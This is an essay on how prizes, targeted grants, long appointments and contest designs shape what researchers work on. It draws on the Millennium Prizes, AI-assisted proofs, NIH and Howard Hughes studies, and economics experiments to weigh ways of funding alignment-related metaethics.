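Mathematics is closer to metaethics than spacecraft engineering is, because mathematicians work with arguments, often alone, and may spend years on a problem without a result. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute, a private foundation, offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems. The oldest was the Riemann hypothesis of 1859, which says that all the important zeros of a certain function lie on a single line. If true, it limits how irregularly the prime numbers are scattered among the whole numbers.

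Arthur Jaffe, the mathematician who devised the Millennium Prizes, told Harvard Magazine soon after the launch that most mathematicians would care much more about having their names in textbooks 500 years later than about the money. A list of 23 problems that David Hilbert drew up in 1900 inspired the prizes. Hilbert offered no money, but Jaffe credited the list with setting the course of twentieth-century mathematics.

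The Clay Mathematics Institute's published aims were also modest. In its volume on the problems, the institute said it wanted to record some of the hardest open questions, recognise historic achievements, show the public that mathematics was unfinished, and stress the importance of working on the deepest problems. Only the last of these aims concerns how mathematicians spend their time.

There is little sign that the prize money has drawn mathematicians to the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematicians interviewed for Scientific American's *The million-dollar math problem hardly anyone is trying to solve*, published in May 2026, said almost nobody was working on it. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University did not expect anything to happen, and James Maynard of Oxford had no good idea how to start. Maynard and Larry Guth had made the biggest advance in decades two years earlier, but Maynard saw it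 as a way around the problem rather than a step towards solving it.

These mathematicians resemble Wentworth's Alice, who gives up on a problem because she sees no way to start. They look for problems hard enough to interest their colleagues but easy enough to allow some progress. A bigger prize makes little difference to someone who sees almost no chance of winning. If a mathematician puts the chance of proving the hypothesis in a year at one in 10,000, the million dollars is worth $100 on average. Raising the prize to $10 million would make it worth $1,000, still much less than the value of a year's work.

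Mathematicians found a way to get credit for work connected with the Riemann hypothesis by proving results that hold if it is true. Hundreds of papers do this, and colleagues can check the proofs without knowing whether the hypothesis holds. Work on metaethics could take a similar form, for example by showing that an alignment scheme would fail if moral realism were true. Such a result would give researchers something to publish and engineers a reason to care whether realism is true, though it would not settle that question.

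The interviews concern one problem out of seven and do not measure the effect of the prize. A proper test would compare the number of people working on all seven problems before and after 2000 with the number working on equally famous problems that had no prize. The only prize the institute had awarded before 2026 is also weak evidence that money motivates mathematicians. Grigori Perelman won it for proving the Poincaré conjecture, a statement about three-dimensional shapes. According to Brilliant's *Millennium Prize Problems*, he refused the million dollars in 2010, saying that another mathematician, Richard Hamilton, had contributed just as much.

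### How AI reached the problems first

In September 2026 an AI system at OpenAI solved the Millennium problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem with a million-dollar prize* reports that about 10,000 AI agents worked mostly on their own for 88 hours, using computing that probably cost millions of dollars. OpenAI did not intend to seek the prize, according to TVP World's *OpenAI claims AI solved a Millennium Prize math problem*, and a million dollars matters less than being first for a company that can spend this much on one problem.

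The result led to a quarrel about credit of the kind that Merton studied. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on the problem with others, told Scientific American that OpenAI had started its system on the problem only after hearing about their progress. OpenAI did not immediately respond to the magazine. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had done important earlier work.

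The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved it and a more general version using an unreleased version of the company's model Claude. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises the announcement and the first reactions. Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts, whereas most of the hundreds of mathematical results OpenAI released in October each came from a single prompt. The Riemann proof draws on much of the number theory of the past 50 years.

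Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. No paper accompanied it because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

Experts usually need months to check a major proof, as Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, points out. This one took about a day. The people who maintain Lean and its main mathematical library, Mathlib, announced the outcome in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They had to establish four things:

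- The library's formal statement of the hypothesis says what mathematicians mean by it. Experts had already examined this statement closely.
- The code compiles without errors. Dozens of people ran it and got the same output.
- The theorem that the code proves is the one in the library, and not something easier with the same name. Two independent programs compared them and found that they matched.
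- The proof does not exploit a bug in Lean. Several separately written checkers accepted it, including two that come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false one.

Andrew Sutherland of MIT told a reporter in 2024 that an AI able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would not be one to look forward to meeting. On the day of the announcement, Sutherland used Claude to help run the checks. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 parts of the code compiled and that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms.

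A 940-page draft proof announced on the same day, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI, fared worse. An expert had been reading it for months. Within about eight hours of its release, readers using AI models reported problems in it. So AI can help judge ordinary written arguments as well as formal code. However, readers who are told about a gap in an argument can usually see that it is a gap in mathematics, but less often in philosophy.

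### A correct proof and an undecided award

Mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but they do not yet understand why. Torres reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects extracting the ideas from the code to take years. The mathematician Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results from that day by how well people had understood them, and put the Riemann proof last.

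The Clay Mathematics Institute responded on 4 December in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026). It called the discovery and formal verification of the proof "a moment of enormous historic significance", but expected the path from there to "the required state of rigorous human understanding" to be arduous. It conceded that its rules were written when computer checking was much less developed, but said that their principles, which concern both correctness and the wide acceptance that comes from understanding, remain valid.

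The statement leaves open whether the institute will grant the award. *What does AI’s proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) reports that the institute's president, Martin Bridson, said that discussions were continuing and that "We haven't decided".

The rules would prevent a quick decision in any case. Under the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Description and Rules* (2022), a solution must appear in a suitable refereed publication, survive at least two years of scrutiny and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. The institute then decides whether to appoint a committee of at least three people to examine the solution. It may relax the publication conditions if experts advise that a solution is probably correct. Even if it accepted the release of the code as publication, it could not award the prize before 20 November 2028.

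These rules require a complete solution and general acceptance, which the institute may judge from articles, conferences and other awards that discuss the work. They do not mention human understanding. Mathematicians might well accept the proof because of the computer checks, long before anyone can explain it. The institute could then say, as its December statement suggests, that acceptance has to come from understanding. Harrison faced a similar demand when the Board of Longitude asked for proof that others could make the watch. In both cases the sponsor had good reason to want more than a working solution but had not clearly asked for it.

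The emphasis on understanding also creates an odd incentive, because the award may depend on explanatory work that the institute has not promised to reward. Someone will have to turn 250,000 pages into an argument that people can follow, which may take a large part of a career. The rules allow the institute to share a prize with people whose earlier ideas made the solution possible, but they don't mention people who explain it afterwards.

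Deciding who deserves the prize may be harder still. The proof builds on the work of many number theorists, and Alpöge made it with a system that a large company built. The institute can divide a prize, but it can also withhold one if it cannot settle who deserves credit. It gives no reasons to people whose solutions it considers and keeps its deliberations secret for 50 years. Secrecy may protect the judges from pressure, but future contestants have a harder time learning what the institute will pay for.

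A sponsor of a metaethics prize could not use the computer check, which would leave general acceptance as the only test. No answer to the main questions of metaethics has won general acceptance, so if the sponsor copied the Clay rules, researchers could reasonably expect that nobody would ever collect the prize.

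## Grants and awards that move scientists between topics

A funder who cannot say in advance what would count as a solution can still give grants for work on a topic, whatever the results, or award recognition prizes, which reward finished work that was not done in response to a stated challenge. Economists and sociologists have measured how both affect what scientists study, mainly in the life sciences, where public databases record who received which grants and who published on what.

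### What it costs to change a scientist's topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's largest public funder of medical research, lets scientists propose their own projects for most of its grants, but it also issues calls that describe research it wants and set money aside for it. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much money it takes to change what scientists work on. NIH staff told Myers they use the calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and the director of one NIH institute said one purpose was to open up relatively neglected fields. A grant programme for a neglected alignment problem would work in much the same way.

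Myers measured how closely each call resembled a scientist's earlier papers with an algorithm that the National Library of Medicine uses to find related articles. Each topic that two documents share adds

*λ*₁ × *λ*₂ / *f*

to their similarity score. Here *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ depend on how often each document mentions the topic, and *f* is how common the topic is across all documents. If one topic is 100 times rarer than another, sharing it adds 100 times as much to the score. Two papers that both mention cells may have little in common, but two that both mention the Zika virus probably belong to the same field.

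Myers then analyzed about 20 million pairings of a scientist with a funding call. On average, the chance that the scientist applied was about 1 in 1,800. In one version of the model, making the call one standard deviation more similar to the scientist's past work raised the chance to about 1 in 435. Increasing the money by one standard deviation raised it only to about 1 in 1,040.

The benefit of similarity was concentrated among the closest matches. *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, reports that being in the top 1% for similarity had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. A funder may therefore gain more by finding the few people whose work is already close to a neglected problem than by offering more money to everyone.

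More money also attracts rivals, which makes applying less worthwhile. Myers could not observe how many rivals each scientist expected, so he estimated this by predicting every scientist's chance of applying and adding up the predictions for each call. When he left expected competition out of the model, the effect of money looked about 40% smaller. Scientists respond to a larger budget, but they also expect others to, as in the models of crowded races.

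According to the online appendix to the published article, scientists would need a fourfold increase in expected funding to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work. The abstract of a 2018 draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), also put this at an extra $1 million a year, but the published abstract gives no dollar figure.

One standard deviation is a short distance. Myers gives the example of scientists who have just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys would be a very similar next project, and testing a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus in monkeys would be one standard deviation further away. Moving from language-model experiments to metaethics would be a much larger change, and the estimate does not show what that would cost.

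Part of the estimated price of getting scientists to change topics reflects equipment, since a single laboratory instrument can cost more than $100,000. Redirecting philosophers could be cheaper because they don't need such instruments. But the estimate also covers the time it takes to learn a subject and scientists' preference for their own topics, which would still matter in metaethics. NIH staff also choose topics that scientists have avoided, perhaps for reasons other than unfamiliarity. This could distort an estimate of the general cost of changing topics, but a funder of neglected problems would face the same reluctance.

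Myers concludes, though, that the scientists who apply for targeted grants may be productive enough to more than cover the extra cost. Before applying, scientists who answered targeted calls and those who proposed their own projects had each led about 17 papers on average. Afterwards, those who answered calls led an average of 10.3 papers, compared with 9.0 for the others, even though reviewers had scored their proposals slightly worse. Nothing in these raw averages suggests that the calls attracted only scientists who had run out of good ideas, but they don't show that the calls made anyone more productive.

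### The penalty for changing fields

Scientists who change direction may also get less credit for the resulting work. Hill and colleagues (2025) measured how far researchers had moved from their earlier work by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those its authors had cited before. They found that a paper's impact tends to fall as this distance grows, and they call this the pivot penalty. A researcher considering metaethics may therefore have to give up an established line of work and expect less recognition for each new paper.

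The penalty for changing topics could arise because newcomers do worse work or because readers overlook good work by outsiders. Training would help with the first problem, while better judging or introductions to people in the field would help with the second. Some scientists may also change topics because their old research was going badly, in which case the change did not cause all of the loss. An independent reviewer suggested in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025) that the timing of rewards might explain some of the pattern, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure how far scientists had moved.

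*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026), a study of doctoral admissions, helps to separate these explanations. It reports that applicants who want to change discipline face a penalty even before they have a reputation or professional network to lose. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of this penalty. This suggests that much of the penalty comes from evaluators' doubts about outsiders, although applicants who know such a person may also be better prepared.

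The doubts may be partly justified, since students who changed discipline were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work. A philosopher who wants to enter alignment research might therefore need a colleague in the field to help with the work as well as provide an introduction.

### Long appointments that tolerate failure

In 1980 NIH reviewers advised the geneticist Mario Capecchi to drop one of the three projects in a grant application because they thought it had almost no chance of working. Capecchi put nearly all his effort into it anyway, knowing he would lose his funding if he had no strong results in time. The project succeeded, and when he applied to renew the grant in 1984, the reviewers wrote that they were glad he had ignored their advice. He shared a Nobel Prize for the work in 2007. Nobody knows how many scientists in his position either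 followed similar advice or ignored it and lost their grants.

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private funder, tries to make it less risky for scientists to change topics. It appoints scientists, usually for five years at a time, rather than funding particular projects. They stay at their own universities and can change direction without asking permission. Scientists who lose their appointment receive another two years of funding while they look for other support. A typical NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a defined project for three to five years, and renewal depends heavily on results.

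Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011), in *Incentives and Creativity*, studied the effects of these terms. Their hypothesis came from a model by Manso in which the best way to encourage exploration is to tolerate early failure, reward long-term success and give researchers useful feedback. The reward for long-term success is meant to discourage idleness.

The institute seems to follow this approach in practice. Azoulay and colleagues studied 73 scientists appointed between 1993 and 1995 and found that about 16% lost their appointment at the first review, and 28% of those who remained lost it at the second. Scientists who had published more were more likely to pass the second review, but not the first.

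In the earlier example of 50 newcomers to a hard problem, a funder who kept 20% at each round had two left after two rounds. At the Howard Hughes rates, 30 would remain. But Howard Hughes appointees already have excellent records, and a funder who kept 30 unproven newcomers for ten years would probably support more unsuccessful work.

Azoulay and colleagues compared the appointees with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but depended mainly on ordinary grants. They excluded people in either group who had no close counterpart in the other. They gave more weight to prizewinners who resembled the appointees in their past publications and grants, and compared how each group's output changed after the appointments.

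The appointments raised the number of papers by an estimated 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most-cited 1% in the life sciences. Appointees also published about 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had published before. This fits the idea that they took more risks, but they also published more papers overall. In the most comparable estimates, total output rose by about a quarter and the number of these failures by about a third, so the failure rate per paper rose only slightly.

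The topics of the appointees' papers are better evidence of exploration. Appointees used newer keywords than the comparison group of prizewinners and repeated fewer of their own. About 8.5% of the keywords on appointees' later papers had also appeared on their earlier ones, compared with 10.4% for the prizewinners. A wider range of journals also cited the appointees' work.

The two groups published similar numbers of papers for about three years after the appointments, and the appointees pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who reviewed the programme at three years would have seen no benefit and might have cancelled it. The same could happen to a grant meant to move people into metaethics, which also takes time to learn.

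It isn't clear how much of the benefit came from tolerance of failure, because Howard Hughes scientists also received generous budgets. They did not publish more papers per dollar than NIH-funded scientists, though Azoulay and colleagues note that good ideas may be scarce, which would make papers per dollar a poor measure of productivity. The extra money is a weaker explanation for the change in topics, since a scientist could spend it on more of the same research.

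Selection is another possible explanation. Universities nominate candidates, and an expert panel may recognise people who are about to do bold work even if their publications don't yet show it. The statistical adjustments can account only for recorded differences. A funder could settle the question by assigning long appointments by lottery among equally good candidates.

Prestige seems to explain little of the result. In *Matthew*, Azoulay, Stuart and Wang (2014) examined citations to papers that Howard Hughes scientists had published before their appointment. The appointment could not have improved these papers, so any increase in citations would be due to the author's new status. The increase was small and short-lived, but it was significantly larger when a paper's quality was uncertain, so prestige might matter more in metaethics.

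Even if the programme works as intended, it may be hard to copy. Its reviewers are leading scientists who spend a great deal of time giving detailed feedback, and Azoulay and colleagues warn that the quality of this feedback could fall if the programme grew. A small field such as metaethics for alignment would need only a few appointments, but it also has few people able to judge the candidates. The institute can also choose people who have already succeeded in their field, and a neglected field may have hardly any.

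### How topics grow after a prize

Long appointments change the work of the people who receive them, but a prize might also influence many other researchers. Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, collected data on 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked each prize to the topics on which the winner had published at least ten papers. After dropping the few topics they could not match, they had 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines.

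Jin and colleagues matched each prizewinning topic with five others from the same discipline that had not won a prize. For the ten years before the award, the two groups had to show no significant difference in the numbers of papers, citations, continuing researchers, new researchers and highly cited scientists from across the discipline, or in the citation impact of the topic's leading researchers. They then followed both groups for another ten years.

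The prizewinning topics began to grow faster in the year after the award. After ten years, they produced 40% more papers and received 33% more citations than the matched topics. They also had 55% more continuing researchers, 37% more new entrants and 47% more star scientists (the most-cited 5% in their discipline). Nearly half of the new entrants were publishing their first paper. Beginners have no earlier line of work to give up, so they may be cheaper to attract than the established scientists in Myers's study.

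Topics varied a good deal around these averages. About 60% of the prizewinning topics grew faster than their matched topics, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Even if prizes caused all of the difference, a funder who gave a single prize could easily see no effect.

Topics also grew more when the prize was specific to one discipline, rewarded recent work or came with money. Jin and colleagues measured how recent the work was by the number of years since the winner had first worked on the topic. After they adjusted for other differences, work that was one standard deviation more recent went with about 15% more extra growth in citations, compared with about 5% for a prize specific to one discipline and 2% for one with money. The comparison is rough because a change of one standard deviation is not equivalent to adding money to a prize, but it fits the evidence from farm machinery that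 prestige can matter more than cash.

In Physics World's *Scientific fields that are awarded prizes see subsequent research boon, finds study*, Uzzi explained that a prize for recent work makes scientists expect a boom, while a prize for ten-year-old work may make them think the best opportunities have gone. This is a problem for metaethics, where colleagues may need many years to find the flaw in an argument. If judges rewarded recent work to attract newcomers, they would have less time to find out whether it was any good.

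### Whether the prizes caused the growth

The main doubt is that prize committees may choose topics that are already about to grow. Committee members talk to colleagues, read unpublished papers and see new techniques before they show up in publication counts. Two topics can therefore look the same on all six measures for ten years while experts know that one has much better prospects. Jin and colleagues call their results statistical associations and do not claim to have shown that prizes cause growth.

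Committees would need to be very good at spotting promising topics for their foresight to produce the whole difference of about 37% in new entrants that Jin and colleagues found, but more modest foresight could produce part of it. Suppose that one topic in five is about to double its number of new entrants, for reasons that experts can see but that have not yet affected the publication record, and that the others will stay the same. Topics chosen at random will then attract 20% more entrants than before, on average. If committees pick a topic that is about to double 64% of the time, the prizewinning topics will attract 64% more on average, which puts them about 37% ahead of the matched topics (1.64/1.20).

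The sudden growth after an award could have been caused by the prize or foreseen by the committee. Matching removes any visible difference between the topics beforehand, so in either case the difference would appear only afterwards. The finding about recent work is ambiguous in the same way. A prize for recent work may attract people, as Uzzi thinks, or committees that reward recent work may choose topics at the start of a boom.

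Jin and colleagues tested whether grants could explain the growth of prizewinning topics. Among 2,853 such topics with NIH funding, funding did not rise after the prize, and it had been no higher beforehand than for the matched topics. Uzzi went further in Physics World, saying that prizes have the effect on science that people usually attribute to money. The test does not support that conclusion, because it covers only one funder and does not rule out other reasons for growth, such as a new technique.

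The study links about four topics to every award, and the committee probably did not mean to honour many of them. If these topics grew as well, the cause may have been the winner's fame or growing activity in the surrounding field. This uncertainty is less of a concern for a prize that names its topic clearly, such as one for work on metaethics in AI alignment.

Prizewinning topics may also have grown by drawing new entrants away from the matched topics. If two topics would each have had 100 new entrants and a prize moved ten from one to the other, the prizewinning topic would have 22% more than the matched one (110 against 90), although it had grown by only 10%. Jin and colleagues found no abnormal change in the matched topics after the award, so a large loss is unlikely.

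Every topic in the study had a prizewinner who had published at least ten papers on it. A prize can draw attention to such a topic because newcomers already have work to build on. The study does not show what happens when a funder gives a prize in an area where hardly anyone has published, which may be the case for the most neglected alignment problems.

### What happens to the winner's neighbours

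A prize might help other researchers working on similar topics by making the area more respectable, or hurt them by drawing readers' attention away from their work to the winner's. In *Status Spillovers*, Reschke, Azoulay and Stuart (2018) tested these possibilities by treating an appointment to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute as a prize. They used keywords assigned by experts to find papers on subjects similar to the appointee's, then compared citations to these papers with citations to papers in other areas.

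On average, citations to the neighbouring papers fell substantially after the announcement. Reschke and colleagues conclude that the drop was more than a shift of attention to the winner, because other scientists also left some of the winner's topics for other work. They suggest that a prize can make a question look settled. Readers who want a reference for an idea may also cite the winner's paper without looking for others.

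A topic can grow while most of the people working on it lose attention, so this need not contradict Jin and colleagues. Suppose a topic receives 100 citations a year, 40 to the winner's work and 60 to everyone else's. If the total rises to 130 after the prize and the winner's work receives 80 of those, the topic has grown by 30%, but citations to everyone else's work have fallen from 60 to 50.

This doesn't explain why scientists left the area in one study and entered it in the other. One possible reason is that a Howard Hughes appointment, unlike a medal, gives one laboratory a large budget for years, which makes the winner harder to compete with. The studies also define an area differently, and a scientist who avoids the winner's exact question may still work on the broader topic.

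The losses could shrink or even turn into gains, depending on scientists' social connections and on how new and prestigious the field was. Reschke and colleagues had argued that an award is most likely to help the winner's neighbours in a young field, where people are still unsure whether the subject is worthwhile. Alignment researchers who work on metaethics may be in this position, since many of their colleagues doubt that the work is useful.

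A prize that makes a question look settled could do harm in metaethics. If the judges rewarded a persuasive but mistaken theory of value, critics might move on to other subjects when the theory most needed criticism. A funder could reduce this risk by sharing the prize among several incompatible approaches, or by awarding it for a good objection instead of a complete theory.

### What winners do next

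The winner of a prize may also leave the topic. The Fields Medal is a top mathematics prize for people aged 40 or younger. In *Prizes and Productivity*, Borjas and Doran (2015) compared medallists with similarly brilliant contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists published less.

The research used data on papers, citations and students, and the decline appeared in every measure of output, according to NBER's summary, *Prizes and Productivity*. The medallists also moved between areas of mathematics far more than the others did. The Week's *How winning awards can drag down productivity* reports that this accounted for about half of the fall, because a paper on an unfamiliar subject takes longer to write. Its example is René Thom, who won the medal for work in differential topology and later became better known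 for catastrophe theory, which studies how gradual changes can have sudden effects.

Comparing medallists with contenders is more convincing than comparing them with ordinary mathematicians, because the contenders had similar records. The comparison still depends on who counts as a contender, and the committee may have noticed differences that don't appear in publication records. There are only a few dozen medallists, all exceptional, so other prizewinners may behave differently.

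Both this study and the Howard Hughes comparison suggest that researchers explore more when their careers no longer depend on steady results. Mathematicians competing for the medal have a reason to stay with subjects they know, and winning removes that reason. A funder could therefore give security to excellent researchers from other fields and hope that some become interested in a neglected one. But Thom chose his new subject himself, and nothing in these studies suggests that researchers with complete freedom would choose metaethics.

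The same freedom is a risk for a field that already has a few good researchers. A prize for work on metaethics could attract newcomers to the subject but also lead its best researcher to leave. Paying the prize as several years of salary for continued work would make leaving less likely, but would give the winner less freedom to explore.

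## Experiments on contests and on where people search

Studies of grants and awards can seldom rule out that a committee simply chose better people or more promising topics. In an experiment, researchers avoid this problem by assigning people to different rewards at random. Economists have run several experiments on contests and on how people search for new ideas. The largest body of evidence on how many people should enter a contest, however, comes from the records of real contests.

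### How many rivals a contest should have

Most tournament models imply that sponsors should keep contests small, because entrants try less hard as their chance of winning falls. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) tested this with data from TopCoder, a company that runs programming contests. The study is observational, since nobody set the number of rivals at random, but the contest format makes it more convincing than most.

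Several hundred programmers typically signed up for each event, and TopCoder divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20. Everyone at the same level had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems, but people competed for rank mainly within their own room. Some never appeared, so one room might have 15 people and another 20. The absentees had not seen the problems or their rivals' names, so it is unlikely that either kept them away. Boudreau and colleagues could therefore compare rooms that worked on the same problem at the same time, adjusting for participants' skill ratings. Their data cover 645 problems and 9,661 contests, where a contest is one room's attempts at one problem.

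Each extra rival lowered the average score by about 4.6 points, and five more rivals would lower it by about 8%. But the best score in the group hardly changed, because a larger group is also more likely to include someone with an exceptionally good solution.

Suppose each of 15 entrants has a 5% chance of finding an outstanding answer. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%. With 20 entrants who try equally hard, it would be 64%. If the extra competition discourages everyone, each person's chance can fall to about 3.8% before the larger contest does worse than the smaller one.

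The effect depended on the kind of problem. About half of the problems belonged to a single category, such as geometry, and could be solved by a fairly standard method. In one of these, programmers had to calculate how many overlapping playing cards it takes to build a bridge that reaches a given distance over the edge of a table, and 82% of the 264 submissions were correct. Other problems combined several categories, and programmers could not easily tell which approach would work. Of the 338 people who opened a problem about basketball strategy, only 47 solved it.

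Each extra rival lowered the best score by about 5.5 points on single-category problems and raised it by about 2.2 points on combined problems. The difference is statistically significant, but the reported standard errors suggest that the 2.2-point gain could be due to chance. The data are therefore stronger evidence that extra rivals do little harm on uncertain problems than that they help.

This favours open entry to a contest in metaethics, where nobody knows which approach will work. But almost all the rooms had between 15 and 20 people, and a contest on a neglected problem might struggle to attract three. TopCoder also tested every program automatically, so picking out the best of 20 took little effort. In philosophy, judges would have to read every extra entry, and each one would add to the risk that they prefer an argument that is persuasive but wrong.

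Money seems to have mattered little. Only about a third of the contests offered cash, and extra rivals had much the same effect whether or not a contest did. Programmers cared about their public ratings, which some large technology companies used in hiring. A new contest in metaethics could not offer ratings like these until employers or colleagues respected its results.

### One large prize or several smaller ones

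Graff Zivin and Lyons (2021), in *The Effects of Prize Structures on Innovative Performance*, ran a true experiment on how to divide prize money. They held a contest with the Mexican office of Thermo Fisher Scientific, a biotechnology company, for its employees, other technology workers and students. The 184 participants had 54 hours over a weekend to design software that would help small clinics and laboratories in Mexico use high-quality medical equipment. About half worked alone, and the rest formed 39 teams.

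After registration closed, Graff Zivin and Lyons randomly assigned each individual or team to one of two contests, each with $15,000 in prizes. The best entry won the full amount in one contest, while the top ten entries shared it in the other, with prizes ranging from $6,000 for first place to $600 each for fifth through tenth.

About a third of entrants submitted something in each contest. Industry experts ranked the entries in the single-prize contest almost 25% higher for novelty, but no higher for functionality, ease of use, range of uses or fit with the task. A difference on one criterion out of five may well be due to luck. Graff Zivin and Lyons had a clear prediction in advance only for novelty, which makes luck less likely, but the result still comes from only 42 submissions.

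Teams were about 50% more likely to submit an entry when there was a single prize, but individuals were not. Graff Zivin and Lyons treat this comparison as exploratory because the groups were so small. They think a single large prize encourages people to take risks. However, people who were more willing to take risks did no better in the single-prize contest than more cautious people, which is some reason to doubt this explanation.

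Most participants in both contests said they would have preferred several prizes, and so did the eventual winner of the $15,000. They could not act on this preference because they had signed up before learning how the money would be divided. The experiment shows how people behave once they have entered, but not who would enter. A single prize might produce bolder work from entrants but discourage other people from entering. For a neglected problem, the loss of entrants could easily matter more than the bolder work.

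### Rewarding later success

Contestants in a short contest have little time to fail and start again. According to Manso's model, which underlies the study of Howard Hughes scientists, incentives should tolerate early failure and reward later success. Ederer and Manso tested this idea in a laboratory experiment (*Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, 2013).

Participants ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 rounds, choosing its location, its recipe, and the colour and price of the lemonade. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour green lemonade in the business district, and admitted to never having tried another location. This advice worked fairly well, but the most profitable strategy was to sell cheap, sweet pink lemonade near the school. A participant who moved there without changing the recipe and price would earn less at first.

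Ederer and Manso randomly assigned participants to different pay schemes. Some received a fixed wage, some half of all their profits, and some half of their profits from the last ten rounds only. Two other groups also received half of their later profits, but the experiment ended for them after round ten if their early profits were too low. One of the two received compensation if that happened.

| Pay scheme | People | Early choices away from the business district | People at the school in the last round |
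|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 51 | 60% | 60% |
| Half of all profits | 46 | 51% | 40% |
| Half of later profits | 47 | 82% | 80% |
| Half of later profits, with dismissal | 71 | 47% | 45% |
| Half of later profits, with dismissal and compensation | 78 | 59% | 65% |

The last column leaves out people the experimenters dismissed. Among participants in the three schemes without dismissal, those paid for later profits also made the highest average profits over all 20 rounds, although they received the least pay.

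People still made an effort when their pay scheme tolerated early failure. They earned nothing for their early rounds, but they had a good reason to work because what they learned would help them earn more later. Even in those rounds, they spent more time on their decisions than people on a fixed wage did. Over the whole experiment, 82% of them kept careful records, compared with 55% of those on a fixed wage.

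The threat of dismissal removed most of the benefit. Participants could keep their place by following the old manager's advice, and many did. A researcher whose grant is up for renewal faces a similar choice. Compensation for dismissal restored some of the exploration, which suggests that promising support after a failed project could help even when a funder will not promise to renew the grant.

A pay scheme might also act as a hint, because someone whose early profits don't count could guess that the experimenter expects a better strategy to exist. To check this, Ederer and Manso showed 70 other people both schemes and had each roll a die to determine which one they would get. Of those paid only for later profits, 69% finished at the school, compared with 39% of those paid for all profits. The hint therefore cannot explain most of the difference.

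Paying for later success works less well when success is unlikely. In a second experiment, 30 people chose in each of two rounds whether to stay at home or look for gold on one of two mountains. The familiar mountain had gold half the time, while the unfamiliar one had gold in both rounds or in neither. A find was worth 100 to the sponsor and 10 to the participant, and searching cost the participant 0.25 on the familiar mountain and 0.75 on the unfamiliar one.

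Suppose the sponsor pays only for gold found in the second round, and *p* is the chance that the unfamiliar mountain has gold. Trying it in the first round costs 0.75. If it has gold, the participant's expected gain in the second round rises from 4.75 to 9.25. Trying it is therefore worthwhile for someone who doesn't mind risk if

4.5*p* > 0.75,

or if *p* is above about 17%. If the sponsor pays for both rounds, exploring also means giving up a good chance of payment in the first round, and *p* has to exceed about 38%. Exploring increases the total amount of gold when *p* is above one third.

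With a 35% chance of gold, 24 of the 30 participants explored when only the second round counted toward pay, compared with 9 when both rounds did. With a 5% chance, only 2 explored when just the second round counted, while 17 stayed at home, and the sponsor earned about a fifth less than when it paid for both rounds. If researchers believe that a problem in metaethics is nearly hopeless, tolerating early failure may give them a comfortable year without getting them to attempt the problem. The funder would need to offer a larger reward for success, check that people were working, or choose people who think the odds are better.

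Huang (2025) registered a *Replication of “Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?”* with at least 379 people in China and 144 in the United States. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

### When a good option stops the search

The old manager's letter gave people a reason not to look elsewhere. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) tests more directly whether accurate information about one option can leave a group worse off. Wentworth uses the streetlight image for researchers who choose problems on which they can show progress. In this study, the option people have information about really is valuable, but an unexplored one may be better.

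The experiment ran online in December 2024, with 180 people who played 720 rounds in groups of five. Each group faced five mountains, each with a 60% chance of hiding a topaz, a 20% chance of a ruby and a 20% chance of a diamond. In one version, the gems were worth 1, 6 and 11 respectively. The players took turns choosing a mountain, saw what everyone had found, and then chose again. Several people could choose the same mountain and each receive its full value. In some rounds, the experimenters revealed one mountain's gem at the start.

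Suppose they reveal a ruby. A player who chooses it twice earns 12. A hidden mountain is worth 4 on average, so a player who tries one first and then takes the better of the ruby and whatever they found expects to earn 4 + 7 = 11. A player who cares only about their own earnings therefore takes the ruby. But if one player explored, the other four would each gain 1 on average, because they could switch to a diamond if the explorer found one. After subtracting the explorer's expected loss of 1, the group would gain 3 on average.

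When players have no information, all the mountains look alike, so they can spread out without giving up any expected earnings. They will probably find at least one diamond, and each expects to earn about 13 over the two periods. Knowing where a ruby is lowers each player's expected earnings by about 1.

People behaved roughly as this reasoning predicts. When groups knew where a ruby was, the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 39 percentage points. Their earnings fell by about 5%, and they were 56% less likely to find a diamond when there was one. Information about a topaz made no significant difference, and information about a diamond helped.

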